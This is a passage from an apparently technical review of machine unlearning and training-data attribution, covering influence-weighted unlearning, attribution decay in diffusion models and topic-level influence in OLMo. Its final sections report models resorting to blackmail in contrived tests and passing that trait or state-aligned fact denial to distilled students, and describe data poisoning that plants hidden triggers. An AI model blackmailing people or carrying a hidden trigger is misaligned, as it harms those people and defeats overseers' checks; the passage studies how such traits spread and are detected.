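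Fan and colleagues found that influence estimates for the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.992 with estimates for the whole network. They compared these estimates with each other, not with retraining, so both could miss the same images. The high correlation is therefore consistent with Feldman and Zhang's finding that retraining only the last layer missed nearly all memorised images.

They also compared different weights for deleting a class from CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in percent.

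| Weights | Forgotten class | Retained training images | Test images | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 75.9 | 72.4 | 29 |
| Gradient size | 0.9 | 91.7 | 83.2 | 43 |
| Loss | 0.02 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 35 |
| Influence | 0.02 | 98.6 | 92.9 | 56 |

Influence weights preserved 5.6 points more test accuracy than loss weights, a much clearer advantage than in the RapidUn experiments with language models. The gap between equal weights and the rest is harder to interpret, because the figures in the first row are the same as those for the ordinary gradient ascent baseline, which may have updated more than the last layer. That difference would matter a great deal, since IMU's test accuracy fell to 62% when it updated every layer.

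Using fewer images also helped. With only the most influential 5% of the forget set, IMU still reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, and test accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 91.2% with the whole set. A random 5% would have been a useful control, because a small change to a network's last layer can stop it from predicting a class, and almost any images of that class might be enough to produce that change.

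IMU had much less effect when the forget set was a random 10% of the images. The next table shows accuracy on the forget set, where the goal is to match the retrained network's accuracy.

| Data set | Original network | Gradient ascent | IMU | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.7 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 75.7 |

IMU closed only about a sixth of the gap to retraining on CIFAR-10 and a fifth on CIFAR-100. Changing the last layer can suppress a class, but the earlier layers may still represent individual memorised images much as before. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the unchanged layers could leave a network partly vulnerable to attacks that probe its internal representations.

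### FaLW and confidence on unseen images

IMU's weights show where to push hardest, but fixed weights don't show when to stop. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, estimate a stopping point for each image from the network's confidence on unseen images of the same class. If $p_i$ is the current probability of the correct class for forget image $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability on held-out images of its class, then the basic weight is

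$$w_i = 1 + \text{sign}(z_i)\tanh|z_i|, \qquad z_i = \frac{p_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the network gives unseen planes a mean probability of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A forget image at 0.99 gets a weight of 1.96. The weight falls to 1 when the probability reaches 0.8 and to 0.24 at 0.7, so the unlearning update weakens as the network starts to respond to the image as it would to one it has never seen.

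This method uses loss, since the probability of the correct class is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. Like calibrated loss, it corrects for difficulty with a baseline, but its baseline is the class average instead of a reference model's loss on the same image. Every plane therefore has the same target. A retrained network might give a typical plane a probability of 0.99 and an unusual one 0.05, so FaLW would tend to push the typical plane too far and stop too early on the unusual one, though the class average could still be correct.

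Yu and colleagues designed FaLW for forget sets with many images from a few classes and few from the rest. They argue that real requests look like this because, for example, a shopper's records reflect that person's interests. For classes with few images in the forget set, FaLW raises $\tanh|z_i|$ to a smaller power, so the weight responds more strongly to a given deviation.

The table compares FaLW with SalUn, an existing method that relabels the forget images and updates only the parameters most relevant to them, when deleting 30% of CIFAR-100. A higher $\gamma$ means a more uneven forget set. The average gap is the mean difference from a retrained network in accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets and in a membership inference score.

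| $\gamma$ | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, SalUn | Forget accuracy, FaLW | Average gap, SalUn | Average gap, FaLW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 19.3 | 21.8 | 19.7 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.29 | 1.30 |

FaLW came closer to retraining in every case, including with a balanced forget set. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 10% of the images deleted and $\gamma = 1$, its average gap was 0.35, compared with 2.45 for SalUn.

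These averages give little weight to classes with few forgotten images. At $\gamma = 2$, FaLW's overall forget accuracy was within about a point of the retrained network's, but in the classes with the fewest forgotten images it was 13 points lower, or 19 points lower without the adjustment for those classes.

### Influence-derived changes to images

Influence estimates can also guide changes to the images themselves. Wu and colleagues tested Deep Perturbation Learning (DPL), a method originally designed to improve ordinary training. They adapted it to unlearning by computing $v = H^{-1}g_F$, where $g_F$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set. For a training image $x$ with label $y$, they then found the direction in which to change the pixels:

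$$\delta_x = \nabla_x \left\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y),\ -v \right\rangle$$

The aim is that training on the altered images will move the parameters roughly where removing the forget set would have moved them.

An audit of the public code found two errors. The program computed the pixel changes on randomly cropped and mirrored images but applied them to the originals, so a change meant for one part of a picture could alter another. It also changed the labels by amounts so small that rounding erased the changes. Wu and colleagues corrected the pixel changes and left out the label changes in their later comparisons.

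They then tested three possible uses of DPL for forgetting 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, using three random seeds. Each use had to meet criteria fixed in advance.

| Use of the altered images | Comparison | Seeds that met the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| To cause forgetting directly | The same update with unaltered images | 0 of 3 |
| To preserve accuracy during another unlearning method | Training on unaltered retained images | 1 of 3 |
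| To provide a starting point for adversarial unlearning | Two simpler starting points | 0 of 3 |

Adversarial unlearning trains a network on slightly altered versions of the images it should forget, with deliberately wrong labels. Using DPL as the starting point added 47 to 63 seconds, and the whole procedure took 30% to 36% longer than with the faster of the two alternatives.

When used directly to forget, DPL left accuracy on the forget set at 100% in the most favourable version for one seed, compared with 94.6% for the retrained network. When DPL was used to preserve accuracy, test accuracy rose by 1.4 points for one seed, but a measure of membership inference moved 2.1 points further from its value for the retrained network, which shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide.

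These negative results cover random deletion and one use of influence. Even if the estimated parameter change is right, altering pixels may not be able to produce it. The results therefore aren't evidence against using influence to weight examples, as IMU does.

Choosing which examples to unlearn has mainly saved time, and the largest saving required cutting the retain set as well. IMU's smaller selections also preserved accuracy in class deletion, though random selections might have done the same. Setting how strongly to unlearn each example has had clearer benefits. Influence weights preserved more accuracy than loss weights in class deletion, and FaLW came closest to matching retraining by comparing confidence, and therefore loss, with a baseline. The influence-based methods gained little for random deletions, where IMU was still far from matching retraining and DPL showed no reliable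 benefit.

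## When no single example changes the output

An unlearning method can skip some photographs because the classifier would behave much the same without them. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT argue that an image generator trained on enough data would behave much the same without any one of its training images. They published their experiments in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. According to MIT's press release on the work, *When AI art has no author* (WebWire), one could often remove any single image, every image by one artist or every photograph of one person from the training data without changing a generated picture. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay.

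### The diffusion ensemble

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Dai and Gifford replaced the usual single model with a diffusion ensemble, a collection of smaller models that each train on a different slice of the data. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) sets out the steps for an ensemble of this kind:

1. Start from random noise, and let every model predict the noise in the picture.
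2. Average the predictions, subtract the average, rescale the picture and add a little fresh noise. Repeat until the picture is finished.
3. To remove a training image, switch off every model whose slice contained it.
4. Generate the picture again from the same noise and compare the two versions.

The slices must overlap so that removing one image doesn't also remove another. With four models, for example, each image could go to two of them. Removing an image that went to models 1 and 2 leaves models 3 and 4, and any image that went to a different pair is still in at least one of those. Four models have only six pairs, but 20 models with ten per image have 184,756 combinations, so a fairly small ensemble can give each of 160,000 images its own combination.

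Gifford describes this as the first exact method for large-scale deletion. It is exact in that nothing of the image remains, but the result differs from retraining without the image, which would keep models 1 and 2 and train them on the rest of their slices. Switching them off also discards what they learned from every other image, so the measured change probably overstates the effect of the one image. A small change is therefore more convincing evidence that the image had little effect.

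### How the effect shrank with more data

For each generated picture $y$, Dai and Gifford made every alternative version $y_{-i}$ by removing one piece of the training data at a time. They call the distance to the most different version the counterfactual radius:

$$r(y) = \max_i\, d(y, y_{-i})$$

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, including CIFAR-10 and sets of faces and paintings. The radius shrank along an inverse power law, $r \approx c\,n^{-\alpha}$ for $n$ images. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, going from 256 images to 160,000 would divide the radius by 25. A larger data set has more possible removals that could change the output, so a falling maximum is stronger evidence than a falling average would be.

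Under a power law, the radius approaches zero but never reaches it. Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that the output "doesn't change much", which fits a power law better than the press release does. Yavuz reproduces a figure from the study showing a picture from a model trained on works by 744 artists, alongside the 744 versions the model would have generated, each with one artist missing. The release describes the same pattern for images, artists and people but gives no separate effect sizes.

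Dai and Gifford also trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same data, and the ensembles' pictures were about as good as theirs by standard measures, but the ensembles did very poorly when there was little data. This suggests another explanation for the decay. With a small data set, each part of the ensemble is trained on few images, so the parts may differ, and switching some of them off would change the picture a lot. With a large data set, the parts may have learned nearly the same thing, so switching some off would change the picture little.

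To check that the ensemble was not the cause, they trained 1,282 separate models at small scale. The effect of removing data still shrank as the dataset grew. It also shrank when they removed a constant share of the data, and in models that generate from text prompts or class labels.

These checks are good evidence that attribution decay also happens in ordinary models trained on small data sets. At 160,000 images, the evidence comes from ensembles, which may understate the effect of a memorised image because they average models that saw it with models that did not. Commercial generators train on billions of images, and the trend suggests that a single image matters even less to a typical picture they produce, but an unusual request could be different. Yavuz notes that AI tools can infringe directly when someone prompts them to replicate a particular work.

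The radius also leaves out self-influence. Classifiers memorise some images, and a generator could likewise depend heavily on a training image to reproduce it, even if removing that image from the training set barely changed a typical generated picture.

### The argument from removal

Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece did not affect the output, and that if this is true of each piece in turn, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. Gifford goes further and suggests that such outputs are not attributable to anything on the internet, which would matter for fair use and for how authors get paid.

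The first step fails when either of two training examples is enough to produce the same effect, as can happen with near-duplicates. Removing only one leaves the picture unchanged, so under Dai's rule neither example affected it, even though removing both would change it. Data Shapley would give each example some of the credit.

Gifford's broader conclusion doesn't follow from removing things one at a time. An untrained generator would produce only noise, so a trained generator's pictures depend on the training data as a whole.

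Removing all of an artist's work removes some of this redundancy, but other people's imitations remain. Yavuz asks whether a model trained without any of David Hockney's paintings could still produce something like *A Bigger Splash*. Dai calls such cases speculative but says the model could if its data contained traces of the painting, and Yavuz gives parodies as an example. The parodies would not exist without the original, so Hockney's painting would have influenced the output through them, even though deleting it from the data set would not change the output.

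The narrower claim that no single piece is necessary is still useful to someone who wants to know whether deleting their own picture would change a generator's output, but it is a poor basis for deciding whom to pay. Dai finds it ironic that, if training on people's data is infringement, training on more of it makes the output less infringing.

Attribution decay also makes it harder to rank examples, whether by loss or by estimated influence. When every true effect is close to zero, even small errors in the scores can change the order considerably. The obvious remedy is to measure the contribution of groups of examples instead.

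### Averaging influence over types of text

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, took this approach with OLMo3-7B, a language model whose training data are public. Because they considered influence scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, they sorted documents into 576 bins by topic and format (24 of each) and averaged the scores in each bin. They used TrackStar to score a sample of 5.68 million documents, with up to 10,000 per bin.

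Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. If the errors in single scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 scores has an error of about 0.01. A difference of 0.05 between two bins would be undetectable from one document in each bin but clear from the averages. But errors shared by a whole bin do not cancel, and gradient scores often depend on a text's length or format.

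They scored the documents against four tests. SocialIQA has questions about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge has science questions that require reasoning, and the two MMLU sections test knowledge of social science and of STEM. The table shows how closely each test's pattern of influence across the bins matched SocialIQA's. It also shows each test's score for the most striking bin, customer-support text about literature, in standard deviations from that test's average.

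| Test | Correlation with SocialIQA | Literature, customer support |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1 | +16.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −1.9 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | −7.3 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | −5.8 |

The other three tests correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Documentation was the format that supported them most, while SocialIQA drew more on literature, writing about social life, and questions and answers. Social-science knowledge was thus much closer to STEM knowledge than to social reasoning.

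Matlin and colleagues say that the difference doesn't come from a single bin and that SocialIQA's positive influence is spread unusually evenly. The score of +16 makes the claim of even spread hard to accept. The squares of the 576 standardised scores add up to 576, and this bin alone contributes 256, or 44% of the variation. Leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests to about 0.35 to 0.37, which is still well below 0.76, so the contrast would be weaker but still present.

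The sign of a bin's influence can also depend on how one defines the behaviour. When Matlin and colleagues accounted for whether the model's answers were correct, the same bin's score for ARC-Challenge rose from −1.9 to +6.0.

A bin's average also differs from its total contribution. The largest bin in the full corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but the sample represents most bins about equally. A common type of text with a modest average could therefore matter much more in total than a rare type with a high average. Predicting the effect of removing a whole bin would require at least multiplying its average by its size, and overlap between bins could still make the result misleading.

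### Checking the map by unlearning

Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model without each type of text would take far too much compute, so Matlin and colleagues used unlearning. For each of the 24 topics, they made the model unlearn the documents with the highest influence on a test, and compared the drop in accuracy with the result of unlearning random documents from the same topic. With three random seeds, this gave 72 comparisons per test. The table shows the median extra drop in accuracy from unlearning the influential documents, in percentage points.

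| Test | Extra loss of accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | +0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The result is small but clear for SocialIQA, weak for MMLU STEM, and absent for MMLU Social Sciences. For ARC-Challenge, the random documents did slightly more damage. Matlin and colleagues therefore call the confirmation partial.

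Because both sets of documents come from the same topic, the comparison also tests the document scores rather than the map. A difference between the sets is evidence that the scores contain some information within a topic. It doesn't show that literature matters more to social reasoning than, say, software does. A direct test of that would compare the damage from unlearning random documents on different topics. Unlearning can also damage abilities that the forgotten text never contributed to.

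Matlin and colleagues later repeated the study on two other open models, Comma and DCLM-Baseline, which were trained on different data. Unlearning was again selective on both, but which text was influential depended on each model's training data. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, an account of the study by OLMo's developer, Ai2, sensibly warns against reading the study as advice to add more literature.

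### Traits passed on through distillation

Sorting by topic doesn't help if the influential examples have no topic in common. This can happen in distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's responses. The student can pick up the teacher's unwanted traits as well as its abilities, even from responses that look harmless.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a Gemini model that became confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For both traits, they found small sets of prompts where using a different teacher's responses removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not.

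*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) largely reproduced the blackmail result with open models. The teacher, a Gemma model, blackmailed someone in nearly every run of the test. The student, a Nemotron model, did so in about 5% of runs before training on the teacher's responses to 20,000 ordinary prompts.

| Training data for the student | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| All the teacher's responses | 25.8% |
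| 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Same prompts, answered by a model that rarely blackmails | 8.7% |

Deleting the 844 role-play prompts had no effect on the trait, but replacing their answers removed most of it. As in the abstention experiments, the remaining responses may have taught the same trait, and the new answers may have taught a different behaviour.

Another of Conmy's experiments shows that new answers can strongly change a trait, whatever its source. A Llama student learned to repeat Chinese state positions from a Qwen teacher. After training, it denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test, up from 1%. Filtering could not help, because only 4 of the 20,000 responses touched on sensitive Chinese topics. Adding 660 honest answers on those topics cut the rate to about 5%, even though every original response stayed in the data. A successful replacement is therefore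 weak evidence about which examples caused a trait.

The effect of a group of examples can also depend on the harmless data around it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that poisoned examples that did little alone created a hidden trigger when combined with clean ones.

### Signals too small to see in one example

When teacher and student start from the same parameters, there is a mathematical reason to expect a signal in every response. Anthropic researchers proved that one small enough gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified calculation shows why. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the shared starting point, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output on some input. The teacher's output then differs from the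 student's by about $J\delta$. A step of size $\eta$ on the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, and

$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

No input can push the student away from the teacher, whatever its subject. Each push may be tiny, but thousands of them add up.

This kind of transfer is called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that in language models it results from fine-tuning with LoRA. Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain Conmy's results, since the teachers and students came from different model families.

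Influence estimates can reveal signals that no reader could find. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned models on lists of uniformly random numbers. They used gradients to estimate how much each number pushed the model towards naming a particular favourite animal, then used those estimates to choose which numbers to leave out of the training loss. This changed the models' stated favourite. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between random seeds, so they had no fixed meaning that a filter could look for. The work is preliminary, and Long and Paulo are unsure why the method succeeds.

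In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to identify a hidden trait without knowing it in advance. They used data from an earlier project, Phantom Transfer, which has both a poisoned and a clean set of teacher responses. They report that their unsupervised method, GradDiff, can identify the poisoned trait.

Gradient differences help here for the same reason that averaging helped Matlin and colleagues. A poisoned response's gradient mostly reflects its prompt and ordinary wording. Subtracting the average gradient of clean responses from that of poisoned ones removes much of what the two groups share, which can expose a small shift common to the poisoned responses. That shift could reveal what the student learns from the data without identifying any single response whose deletion would prevent the learning.

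The signal in this data may be less hidden than it seems. Conmy questions whether the original Phantom Transfer filters caught indirect associations, such as rain or fish and chips in responses from a teacher with a London-related trait. If the filters missed them, part of the trait came from clues that a more careful reader could have found.
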